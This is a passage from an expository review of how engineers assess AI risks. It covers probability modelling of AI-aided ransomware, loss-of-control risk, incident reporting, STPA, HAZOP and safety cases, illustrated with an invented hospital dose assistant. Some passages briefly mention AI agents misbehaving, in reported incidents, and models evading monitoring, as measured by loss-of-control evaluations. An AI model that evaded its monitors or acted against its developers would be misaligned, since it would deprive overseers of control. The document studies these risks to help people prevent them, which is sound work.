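The steps used to estimate an attack's probability of success come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining access and moving between machines. In the model, the attacker has to succeed at every step, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each step, each conditional on success at the step before.

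One of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized firms. To estimate how many such gangs there were before AI made a difference, they start with about 700 known or presumed criminal affiliates and narrow these down by size, target and technique to about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. They estimate 200 attacks per gang per year, with a range from 75 to 500. They also estimate that about a tenth of attacks succeed technically and that about 30% of those lead to a payment. This gives 2,000 attacks, 200 successful break-ins and 60 ransoms a year.

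These figures are rough, but people can dispute each one separately and see which ones come from data. Murray and colleagues found some evidence on successful attacks (about three or four per criminal per year) but very little on failed ones. One of their estimates of total attacks therefore divides the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of 10%. If the true rate were 5%, that estimate would double, but the number of successful attacks would stay the same.

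To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. For the ransomware scenario, the nine experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than those from a language model simulating experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used only the language model's estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

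Past rates can also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues cite a fall in average payouts to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit, from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the group. As AI spreads, it will become harder to find recent attacks that didn't involve it, so the baseline will get older. Even so, cyber misuse is close to the best case for this method, because analysts have a catalogue of steps and a long record of attacks by humans, and only have to estimate how AI changes them.

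Quantitative modelling is much harder for catastrophic loss of control, which means, roughly, that people can no longer constrain, reverse or stop what AI systems do in time to prevent serious harm. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that such modelling fails at every stage. No accepted scheme divides the threat into steps, no such catastrophe has ever happened, and tests of whether models tend to act against their developers' wishes are too immature to supply the inputs.

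The lack of a precedent wouldn't rule out hazard analysis on its own. The Minuteman contractors had no precedent either, but they had failure rates for the parts. For loss of control, analysts have neither a record of the catastrophe nor reliable rates for the steps that might lead to it.

The first gap may be starting to close. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and then into 13 aspects that evaluators can measure. This could help developers decide what to fix in a particular model. But converting a score on an evasion test into the probability that a model will evade its monitors next year requires a record of how such scores have related to events, and for catastrophes there are no events to compare them with.

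### Incident reports as a source of rates

More failure data will become available. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). OpenAI had already published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026).

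It is tempting to put numbers like these into a fault tree, but a rate needs a denominator. The number of published incidents is roughly

uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone notices and publishes.

Only the result, 19, is known. If OpenAI's agents had carried out 1.9 million tasks in the period, the published failures would amount to one in 100,000 tasks. With 1.9 billion tasks, they would amount to one in 100 million. And if only a tenth of failures came to light, the true rate would be ten times higher in both cases. (The task counts are invented.)

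Developers could presumably supply the total number of tasks from their usage records, but that would be a crude measure of exposure. An agent that only summarises documents has no chance to break into somebody else's server, so millions of summaries provide almost no evidence about how often agents with internet access do. A useful report would give the number of tasks with the same model version, tools and permissions.

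The reports may also be a skewed sample. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers publicise good examples and leave out failures. Records often lack details of which tools the AI used, and it can be hard to tell how much the AI contributed to an incident. Accounts of the damage also differ widely, which makes it difficult to check a model's predictions against past incidents.

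Counting past events will be least useful for the worst ones. As Jackson and colleagues explain, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No society would want to wait for enough of these events to calculate a rate.

Incident reports are more useful for identifying failure modes than for estimating their rates. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen and belongs in the table, whatever the number of uses. A developer that logs both failures and uses could also get usable rates for common, minor failures, at least until it changes the model.

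### Failure modes nobody has listed

The main objection to adapting the old methods is that adding AI-specific failure modes covers only those somebody has already thought of. "Drift" is on Chambers's list because engineers have already seen learned systems drift. Adelard points out that an image classifier doesn't hallucinate, so a list based on engineers' experience with classifiers would probably have left hallucination out. Today's lists may have similar gaps for the next kind of system. Younus and colleagues make the same complaint about FMEA in general, saying that identifying failure modes becomes speculative when a technology has no failure history.

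*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms from frontier AI have never happened and nobody has thought of them, whereas in finance or public health, history and theory reveal at least part of the range of possible disasters. Others, who would start with the whole system, object that harm can arise even when every part works as designed.

Defenders reply, among other things, that the general guide words don't depend on a list of known AI failures, as "other than" showed in the hospital case. This is true, but a guide word only prompts a question, and the team has to think of the answer. A guide word also needs a clear intention to deviate from, and a learned model often has no explicit specification, as Kroll and Berzins observe in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022). The hospital intends the model as a whole to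 give the right dose, but it has no such intention for the model's fourth layer. The team therefore learns little from a deviation such as "wrong extracting", which Qi and colleagues list at that level, beyond the fact that something inside went wrong.

Another reply is to start the search for hazards from the system's features rather than from familiar accidents. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others in which assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what harm could result from the system's competence as well as its incompetence, and they give a risk band with its assumptions instead of a precise probability. This should reveal some hazards that a list of past incidents would miss. Experiments are needed to show whether it reveals more than other methods,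 and people still have to come up with the categories.

The most practical reply is to limit what the system can do, so that the safeguard works whatever the cause of the failure. The IET recommends a layer of fixed rules around the AI as a "safety jacket". For example, the pharmacists' table of maximum doses blocks a fatal overdose whether the model misread a weight or failed in a way nobody has imagined. But it doesn't block a dose that is under the maximum and still wrong for the patient. Adelard adds that tighter limits reduce the benefit of using AI, and that the boundary of safe behaviour is often hard to define when the data are complex.

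Engineers can draw that boundary fairly easily for a factory cart by confining it to a fenced area at walking pace. Nobody has a comparable list of safe outputs for an agent that writes and runs its own code. This may be why both of the worked examples above, the cart and the underwater robot, are vehicles.

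## The view that analysis should start from the whole system

Chambers's worksheets for the factory cart all start from something that goes wrong, such as a camera misled by glare or a biased data set. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that starting from the failures of parts suits hardware but not AI.

### Why failure rates don't carry over to AI

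Khlaaf begins with hardware methods, which require engineers to know what a part is supposed to do, how long such parts usually last and how long a repair takes. Engineers know these things about circuits, so they can treat radiation damage to a circuit as a random failure. FMEA works well for parts like this, but it analyzes them individually, so it misses failures that only appear in the whole system.

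Software failures, by contrast, are systematic. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same moment. Engineers have to change the design to remove the flaw, and they can't work out what to change from a count of how often the failure has occurred.

Makers of conventional safety-critical software therefore rely more on how they build a program than on its failure rate. The more a program has to reduce a risk, the stricter the methods they use to design, check and test it. Khlaaf points out that this approach depends on being able to tell what a system will do from its design and construction. The design of a machine-learning model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". The supplier of the hospital's dose assistant could check every line of the training code and still not know what dose of a blood thinner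 the model would propose for a frail 48-kilogram patient.

Khlaaf concludes that AI has no equivalent of hardware component failure rates, and that such rates wouldn't reveal the most important harms anyway. A system can hurt people while working as its developers intended. One of the paper's sample hazards is a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss a cancer on non-white skin because its training data under-represented some groups of patients, even though no component has failed.

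The claim about rates is too strong. The hospital could get a useful number by counting wrong proposals per thousand orders, as long as it remembered that the number depends on the mix of drugs and patients. This dependence is a weaker objection than Khlaaf's, but it still means the hospital can't copy a supplier's published error rate into a fault tree.

The second claim, that failure rates would miss important harms, doesn't depend on whether anyone can measure those rates. It is also compatible with some use of the old methods. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for finding component defects, as one part of a wider assessment.

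### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed most of the theory behind this view. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, studies each one alone and then combines the results. This works if, among other things, the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and don't affect one another through feedback loops. Leveson and Thomas think these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems, but not for systems that depend heavily on software.

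Their evidence is a series of accidents, including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander had sensors on its legs so that its software could shut down the engines on landing. The sensors normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software engineers had decided to start the program early to even out the load on the processor. The program treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

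In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels didn't register the landing. A protection against reverse thrust in mid-air therefore kept the thrust reversers from deploying. The pilots had made their own uniformity assumption, that the reversers would deploy as they always had, so they applied high engine power to stop sooner. This instead accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

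Leveson and Thomas call safety an *emergent property*, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI, beginning with the lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The lander shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because the dose assistant could crash every Monday morning without being dangerous, as long as the pharmacists noticed at once and had time to work out the doses themselves.

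Dobbe also discusses a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot didn't brake for a lorry crossing the highway and the driver died. US investigators found that the car's designers hadn't built it to identify crossing lorries, and that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Repairing a part wouldn't have fixed either problem. Dobbe recommends stating what must never happen as a constraint on the whole system, then deciding who or what will enforce it. For example, either the vision system must detect crossing traffic, or the car must rely on that system only where missing such traffic can't cause a crash.

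In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar case against relying on AI benchmarks. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) They argue that a model's scores for bias, robustness or alignment describe only one component. Good scores are necessary for responsible design but don't establish that the system is safe. As an example of borrowed evidence, they cite Boeing's argument to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had key differences that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

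These examples show that systems can kill people even when their parts meet their specifications. They don't show how common this is compared with ordinary breakdowns, because the writers chose accidents that illustrate the point. Kroll and colleagues also draw lessons for AI from Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which assumes that organisations building AI will go wrong in some of the same ways as earlier ones. This is plausible, since people in both work under commercial and political pressure, but it is another uniformity assumption.

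### The four stages of STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for applying this view. Analysts treat safety as a control problem and look for ways a person or machine could give an unsafe command, often because of missing or misleading information. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the work into four stages.

The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the invented hospital, one loss is a patient's death or injury. One hazard is that an approved dose is unsafe for the patient in their present condition. Another is that a patient who urgently needs a drug has no approved dose. The hospital's fault tree didn't cover the second hazard because its top event was a wrong dose reaching a patient.

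The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. In the hospital, commands run from the doctor through the language model, the checker and the pharmacist to the nurse who gives the drug. Information comes back through blood tests, nurses' notes and the checker's alerts. The diagram should also include the supplier, which updates the model, and the managers who decide how sensitive the checker should be. Each controller has a *process model*, its picture of whatever it controls. The pharmacist's includes the patient's weight and kidney function.

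The team then examines each command for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the pharmacist's approval:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The pharmacist doesn't approve an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis |
| Given wrongly | The pharmacist approves a dose that would suit a much heavier patient |
| Mistimed | The pharmacist approves a dose before a blood result that would change it |
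| Wrong duration | The approval of a daily dose stays in force after the patient's kidneys have weakened |

In the last stage, the analysts work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Possible causes include a broken part, missing feedback, an inaccurate process model and a poor decision rule.

The mistimed approval leads to a scenario in which no component fails. At six in the morning, a patient's latest blood test shows normal kidney function. The model proposes the normal dose of an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. The checker passes it, and the pharmacist approves it at seven. All three decisions are correct given the information available at the time. At nine, the laboratory promptly and accurately reports a new test showing that the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. At ten, the nurse gives the approved dose, as the hospital's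 rules require, and the drug builds up to a harmful level.

The cause is that nothing in the design sends an approval back to the pharmacist when a test result behind it changes. This path isn't in the hospital's fault tree, which requires the model, the checker and the pharmacist all to make a mistake. The team can now require approvals to lapse when a relevant result changes, without estimating how often kidneys fail between seven and ten in the morning. A HAZOP team might have found the same gap by applying the guide word "early" to the approval, so this example alone doesn't show that STPA finds more hazards than older methods.

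### Hazards between people and machines in clinics

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three kinds of AI system and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE. The first warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each dose. The third kind is image generators that artists use for storyboards.

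The researchers found that STPA's stages carried over to all three but needed some changes. The researchers added patients' privacy and, for the artists, creativity to the list of losses. They also drew the boundaries of each analysis around how people develop and use a model, because developers control the data and design but not what the model learns. This is close to Khlaaf's argument.

The sepsis warning is much like the dose assistant. A doctor who trusts an imperfect alert too much, or misreads it, could misdiagnose the baby. Rismani and colleagues argue that auditing only the alert's accuracy might reveal nothing wrong. The control structure also depends on hospital policy. An alert that doctors are free to ignore only informs them, but one that the hospital requires them to use in effect controls them.

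This study shows that analysts can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI. It provides less evidence about what they would have missed without STPA, because Rismani and colleagues didn't compare their results with those of a separate team auditing the components.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot that holds people with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold them because of the radiation. The researchers worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to describe the procedure in eight steps. They examined each step with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, and used STPA to look for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. For example, a radiographer might accept a patient's posture before the patient is still, or a patient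 might move before the robot has returned to a safe position.

Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or misunderstandings of what the robot was doing, rather than from failed components. The researchers tightened all 19 of their original requirements and added eight more. One new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the patient is steady and has agreed, the robot's arms are still, and the radiographer has confirmed. Of the 27 new or revised requirements, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both.

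Timing is prominent partly because of the methods Stefanakos and colleagues chose. "Early" and "late" are two of SHARD's five guide words, and the researchers limited their STPA to human actions. They also analysed a planned procedure rather than a working clinic. They therefore present the requirements as a basis for further testing, not as proof that the robot is safe.

### When a learned program is in control

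Drawing the control structure is harder when the controller is a neural network. A conventional drone has separate modules for tasks such as planning a route and controlling the motors, and an analyst can draw the commands that pass between them. But engineers can instead train a drone by *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The trained network turns sensor readings directly into actions, so there are no modules to draw.

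In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace the missing diagram with the phases of a mission and use experiments to look for unsafe actions in each. They trained a simulated delivery drone and divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, the four types of unsafe action were failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when nothing was there, reacting too late, and not swerving far enough.

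They then tested obstacle avoidance at different wind speeds, using 20 flights to measure performance:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Most of the failures at 9 metres per second came from swerving too little or too much. The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of constant size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion seems generous, because one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed. Even with no wind, the drone came closer to a tree than the 0.25-metre minimum set by the researchers' own safety constraint.

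The experiments revealed a serious weakness, but the resulting wind limit again relies on the uniformity assumption, because it holds only if real flights resemble the simulated ones. Senczyszyn and colleagues found the weakness because they had thought to vary the wind. They acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every scenario, and that real flights may reveal problems their simulator can't reproduce. They planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds but did not report the results.

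### Missing responsibilities in AI companies

STPA can also cover the company that builds a system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA could identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends using it alongside model evaluations and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises extra precautions.

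Carlucci and colleagues studied a fictional AI company whose AI agents write code for its own use, and based it on public documents from real AI companies. They decided against using the older methods. Fault trees trace harm back to failures of parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. FMEA is less suited to risks that arise from interactions between components. HAZOP assumes well-defined steps, each with a clear intention, and doesn't deal with adversaries.

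These are reasonable descriptions of how engineers usually apply the methods, but they don't cover everything the methods allow. For example, an analyst could include "nobody responds to a warning in time" as an event in a fault tree. But the analyst would have to think of it first, whereas STPA includes a question about late commands.

Carlucci and colleagues found many gaps in the public documents. Several control actions, including some that the law requires, had no named person or team to carry them out. Somebody had the authority to expand a model's use, but the documents named nobody with the authority to reduce it. A person could also correctly decide to intervene and still be too late, because feedback arrived late or the company took too long to act on it. The researchers point out that a company may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly, and they haven't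 confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice.

They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts using this method describe work as linked activities and study how ordinary variations in each can combine to cause harm without any single failure. In the hospital, this might happen on an evening when doctors write slightly shorter notes, the laboratory is a little slow and pharmacists approve orders faster than usual.

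### What STPA still assumes

The main advantage of STPA for a novel AI system is that it needs no failure rates. The hospital could carry out the analysis before the model had proposed a single dose, and the results wouldn't depend on next month's error rate matching last month's. This avoids one form of the uniformity assumption. (A fault tree without probabilities avoids it too, so the difference between the two lies mainly in where analysts look for trouble.)

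However, the team still has to draw the control structure correctly. If nurses gave unapproved doses at night, a control structure that left this out would be as wrong as the fault tree. STPA encourages the team to examine the nurse's part in the process, but they will find the problem only if they know or can find out what happens at night.

The language model's process model is even harder to check. Analysts can ask a pharmacist what information led to an approval and why, but they can't get an equally dependable account from a neural network. Senczyszyn and colleagues report that they could find correlations between conditions and the drone's failures, but still had a limited understanding of what caused its decisions.

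The analysis also holds only while the control structure stays as the team drew it. Rismani and colleagues identified a recurring type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change a model's behaviour faster than people adapt their safeguards. For example, the supplier might update the dose assistant to order blood tests as well as propose doses. The hospital would then have a new controller with new commands, and the analysis would need updating. STPA's developers intend analysts to repeat it as a system changes, but analysts can do so only if somebody tells them about the change.

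Repeating the analysis for every update could take a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) describes cost as the main constraint on STPA's use, whereas Leveson and Thomas say the method takes much less time and money than traditional ones. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser* applies STPA to tools that do this and identifies hazards in them too, such as a report that goes out by email with unresolved errors.

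Two teams analysing the same hospital could also reach different results, because each has to decide what counts as a loss, where the system ends and who is a controller. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would plausibly derive different control structures and hazards from the same documents. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, and think these methods should make such judgements open to inspection rather than eliminate them.

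Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, compare their lists, which should reveal some omissions. But analysts who learned from the same textbooks and accident reports may share blind spots, like the hospital's model and checker. Neither study measured how much results vary between teams.

### Deciding whether to deploy

The hospital has to decide whether to start using the dose assistant, but STPA doesn't provide a probability. If the analysis identifies 60 unsafe control actions, some might happen every week and others once in a century, and the analysis doesn't show which are which.

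Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards. They lacked data on how often the events occur, and thought that estimates from public documents would give a false impression of precision. Khlaaf retains a conventional index that combines severity with likelihood, for use within the operating conditions a developer has specified. She leaves the question of how to determine likelihood to future research. The sample entry for the skin cancer classifier rates the hazard as "critical" and "probable" without citing any data for the likelihood rating.

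One reply is that engineers who can remove a hazard don't need to know its probability. The hospital can prevent the kidney accident by making approvals lapse whenever a relevant test result changes, whether the accident would have happened once a month or once a decade. Dobbe's preference for constraints over low probabilities is appealing for the same reason.

But removing one hazard can make another worse. Suppose the new rule would cause one approval in 50 to lapse. In a hospital with 3,000 orders a day, pharmacists would have 60 more orders to review each day, and some patients would wait longer for drugs they urgently need, which is the other hazard on the team's list. To decide whether the rule is worth having, the hospital needs to know roughly how often each kind of harm would occur on its own wards, and STPA doesn't provide those figures.

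## The view that resemblance must be argued case by case

To estimate how often each kind of harm would occur on its wards, the hospital has to reason from observed orders to future ones. Some philosophers and engineers accept such inferences but want the reasons for them stated. If the hospital claims that the dose assistant will do as well next month as it did in a trial, it should name the facts that make the two periods alike and check them.

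### Norton's material theory of induction

The philosopher John Norton supplies a theory for this view in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The two inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the first after testing a few samples, and anyone who relied on the second would soon be wrong.

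The difference comes from chemistry. Samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes that no universal rule justifies inductions, and that facts about its own subject justify each one. Even samples of the same element can differ, because sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.

Norton thinks any universal rule faces the difficulty Ratti raised about the uniformity of nature. A rule that lets people generalise only about "uniform" things is empty until it includes facts like those about bismuth and wax, and then it works only in chemistry.

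For a safety engineer, the most useful part of the theory concerns risk. When an inference rests on a general rule, an engineer can judge the risk only by asking how reliable the rule is overall, and that question has no clear answer. When it rests on a fact, the engineer can investigate the fact. In the hospital, the blanket assumption that next month will be like last month would become a list:

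- The supplier is still running the same version of the model with the same settings.
- Doctors are prescribing roughly the same mix of drugs.
- The record system still stores weights in kilograms.
- Pharmacists still have as long to look at each order.

Somebody could check all four on the first of every month.

Some inferences the hospital needs are quite secure. Two copies of the same model with the same settings do the same calculation, so a result from one hospital's copy should hold for another's on an identical order, apart from any randomness the supplier has added. Inferring from one order to a different one is more like the wax case. Nobody has established a fact about language models, comparable to the uniformity of elements, which implies that if a model doses a healthy 60-kilogram patient correctly, it will also correctly dose a 48-kilogram patient with failing kidneys.

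Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, so the fact that licenses the inference about bismuth needs justification too. The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn press this criticism, arguing that each supporting fact has to be more general than the one it supports, until the chain ends in a circle. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, replies that facts in real sciences don't form a hierarchy of increasing generality. They support one another in many directions, and although some chains of support may lead back to their starting point, anyone who asks for the justification of a central claim can get one. He compares the doubter to a novice engineer who finds every beam of a structure well supported but still doubts that the structure can stand.

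This is a good reply for chemistry, which is the kind of mature science Norton describes, but the study of how learned systems behave is not yet mature. It has fewer established findings to support an inference, and some were measured on models that suppliers have since withdrawn. The hospital can use Norton's theory to work out what kind of support to look for, but that support may not exist.

### Goodman's puzzle and projectibility

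A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why the facts have to be specific. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. Examining more emeralds before then won't show which statement is right, because each green one will also be grue.

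Nearly everyone agrees that "green" is the right word to extend to unseen emeralds. Goodman's term for such a word is *projectible*. He explained the difference by the long record of successful predictions that people have made with "green", while Norton would look to facts about emeralds. (Sceptics about AI safety records have a version of the puzzle of their own.)

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the puzzle to AI tests. A model that does well on a set of legal questions might be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text. Both descriptions fit every answer in the test, but they lead to different predictions when the model has to find the current law itself. More questions of the same type can't show which is right. Similarly, the dose assistant's trial might fit both "proposes suitable doses" and "proposes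 suitable doses when the latest kidney result is on the first page of the record".

Reynolds therefore treats projectibility as a property of a particular inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A benchmark cannot be projectible in itself, because the same score may be strong evidence of how a system will do on more questions from the same template but weak evidence of how it will do in professional work.

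Evaluators usually support extending a result to new cases in one or more of four ways. They can sample the new cases directly, or vary a feature that they suspect matters. They can use background knowledge to explain why other differences are harmless. They can also repeat the test at another site, in another period or on another family of models.

### From the benchmark to the reviewed order

Reynolds works through an invented law firm that wants a model to draft research memos. The same approach would divide the hospital's reasoning into steps like these:

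| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| From benchmark questions to more questions of the same kind | Hold back whole types of question, and check that the model didn't see the answers in training |
| From the benchmark to this hospital's orders | Compare the model's proposals on a sample of real orders with doses that pharmacists worked out beforehand |
| From proposed doses to reviewed orders | Score the same orders before and after the checker and the pharmacist have seen them |
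| From adults to children | Test a separate sample of children's orders |
| From this version of the model to the next | Retest after every update |

Even if the hospital has good evidence for two neighbouring steps, they may not form a chain. One reason is that both studies can miss the same failure. Suppose the supplier shows that the model answers 95% of dosing questions correctly when each question includes all the relevant facts, and the hospital shows that its pharmacists catch 99% of proposals above the maximum dose. Both results are sound, but in one order in a hundred the model overlooks a kidney result in another part of the record and proposes a dose that is below the maximum but still too high for the patient. The supplier's test never required the model to search a record, and the hospital's study counted only doses above the maximum. If the pharmacists' procedure doesn't tell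 them to look for results the model overlooked, up to 30 patients a day could get a wrong dose in a hospital with 3,000 daily orders.

Reynolds looks for such gaps by comparing the first study's conclusion with the second study's starting point in five respects: the system tested, the cases, the operating conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. Here the cases and the outcome differ, so the hospital must provide a further study to connect the two studies.

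Reynolds recounts a similar case involving real products, in which vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because they retrieved material from trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested the tools, those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had inferred the whole product's output from a feature of one component, without observations to connect the two.

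The chain can also fail when the studies match in all five respects. Suppose the hospital tries two models on the same 10,000 orders, with the same pharmacists reviewing the proposals. The figures are invented:

| | Wrong proposals | Caught by pharmacists | Reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the lower benchmark score | 180 | 171 (95%) | 9 |
| Model with the higher benchmark score | 20 | 9 (45%) | 11 |
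| Both together | 200 | 180 (90%) | 20 |

The hospital might truthfully report that a higher score goes with fewer wrong doses and that pharmacists catch 90% of wrong doses. But 11 of the higher-scoring model's 20 wrong doses will reach patients, rather than the 2 those figures imply, because its errors are subtle. The lower-scoring model mostly makes gross errors that any pharmacist would notice, so the higher-scoring model does slightly more harm.

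The calculation the hospital needs is

P(wrong dose reaches patient, given the score) = P(model errs, given the score) × P(pharmacist misses, given the error and the score).

The 90% figure is an average over both models, so it can replace the last term only if, once the model has erred, the score gives no further information about the pharmacists' chances of catching the error. The hospital could correct the prediction from its own data if it had kept separate counts for each model. If it had kept only the average, it would need a new study.

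It could also skip the benchmark and test the complete process on its own orders. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local result makes the benchmark unnecessary for the decision without showing that the benchmark predicted anything. In the law firm example, the firm will accept defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos and tests 200 requests of each of two types. On the first type, 1 memo is defective, and the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%, which supports the claim. When the test adds irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 memos are defective and the upper limit rises to 3.11%, so the result doesn't settle the claim. On the second type, 18 memos are defective and the claim fails, and the firm can't average the three results into a pass.

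The hospital would need far more than 200 orders, because its fault tree put the rate of wrong doses at 5 in 100,000. The results for the law firm are also invented, and Reynolds acknowledges that nobody has yet compared evaluators' decisions with and without such an audit. Still, this kind of audit would have exposed the vendors' missing link before anyone bought the product.

### Safety cases and named doubts

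Safety engineers already set out arguments like this in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The top-level claim might be "the dose assistant is safe enough for adult wards". Smaller claims support it, and test results or other evidence support those.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and managers of high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators had previously told companies which rules to follow. With safety cases, they set goals and left each company to show how it had met them, which suits a technology that changes faster than the rules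 do.

Habli and colleagues also report weaknesses in safety cases. An inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Critics point out that industries have adopted safety cases mainly because they seem sensible, with little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation.

An argument that collects only favourable evidence will tend to persuade the people who wrote it. Some engineers therefore build safety cases by eliminative induction, the method that Ratti illustrated with Sherlock Holmes. They list specific reasons why a claim might be false, called *defeaters*, and try to remove them one at a time. Suppose the hospital claims that the checker stops at least nine in ten of the model's wrong doses. Its list might begin with three defeaters:

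- The checker's trial used doctors' mistakes, and the model may make different ones.
- The checker learned from the same prescriptions as the model.
- Managers may have made the alerts less sensitive since the trial.

The hospital could remove the first problem by testing the checker on the model's own errors, which would also address much of the second, at least for the kinds of error in the sample. Locking the sensitivity setting would remove the third. Another thousand orders without an incident would add almost no confidence if they couldn't have exposed any of these problems. This is the main difference from ordinary counting, where every success adds a little.

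Goodenough and colleagues (2013) proposed expressing confidence as the number of defeaters removed out of the number identified, such as two out of three. This score is useful for tracking progress, but it isn't a probability. One defeater may matter more than all the others. And if a pharmacist thinks of a fourth defeater, the score falls from three out of three to three out of four, even though the checker hasn't changed.

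### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

Defeaters are easier to find if analysts know where to look. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines three possible weaknesses in a safety case for a learned system: the stated context may be wrong, the evidence may be poor or irrelevant, and the claim may not follow from the evidence.

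Burton and Herd's main example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians for a vehicle. Its developers need a description of everything that counts as a pedestrian, but people on crutches, in costume or pushing a wardrobe on a trolley are hard to list in advance. Testing on more images makes the measured error rate more precise but doesn't show that the description is complete. One of their suggestions is to require the vehicle to detect every obstacle instead, human or not, so that the developers no longer need the doubtful description.

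Developers often measure properties such as robustness to small changes in an image, and assume that a network with good scores will avoid the errors that cause accidents. This assumption can be wrong. Burton and Herd regard it as a separate claim that developers have to support by tracing dangerous errors back to their causes.

They also rank the kinds of uncertainty on a four-level scale. The two lowest levels cover chance variation and statistical confidence, where a larger test helps. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether people understand the system and its surroundings well enough to interpret the evidence. The hospital's test on common drugs fell short at the third level, no matter how many orders it covered.

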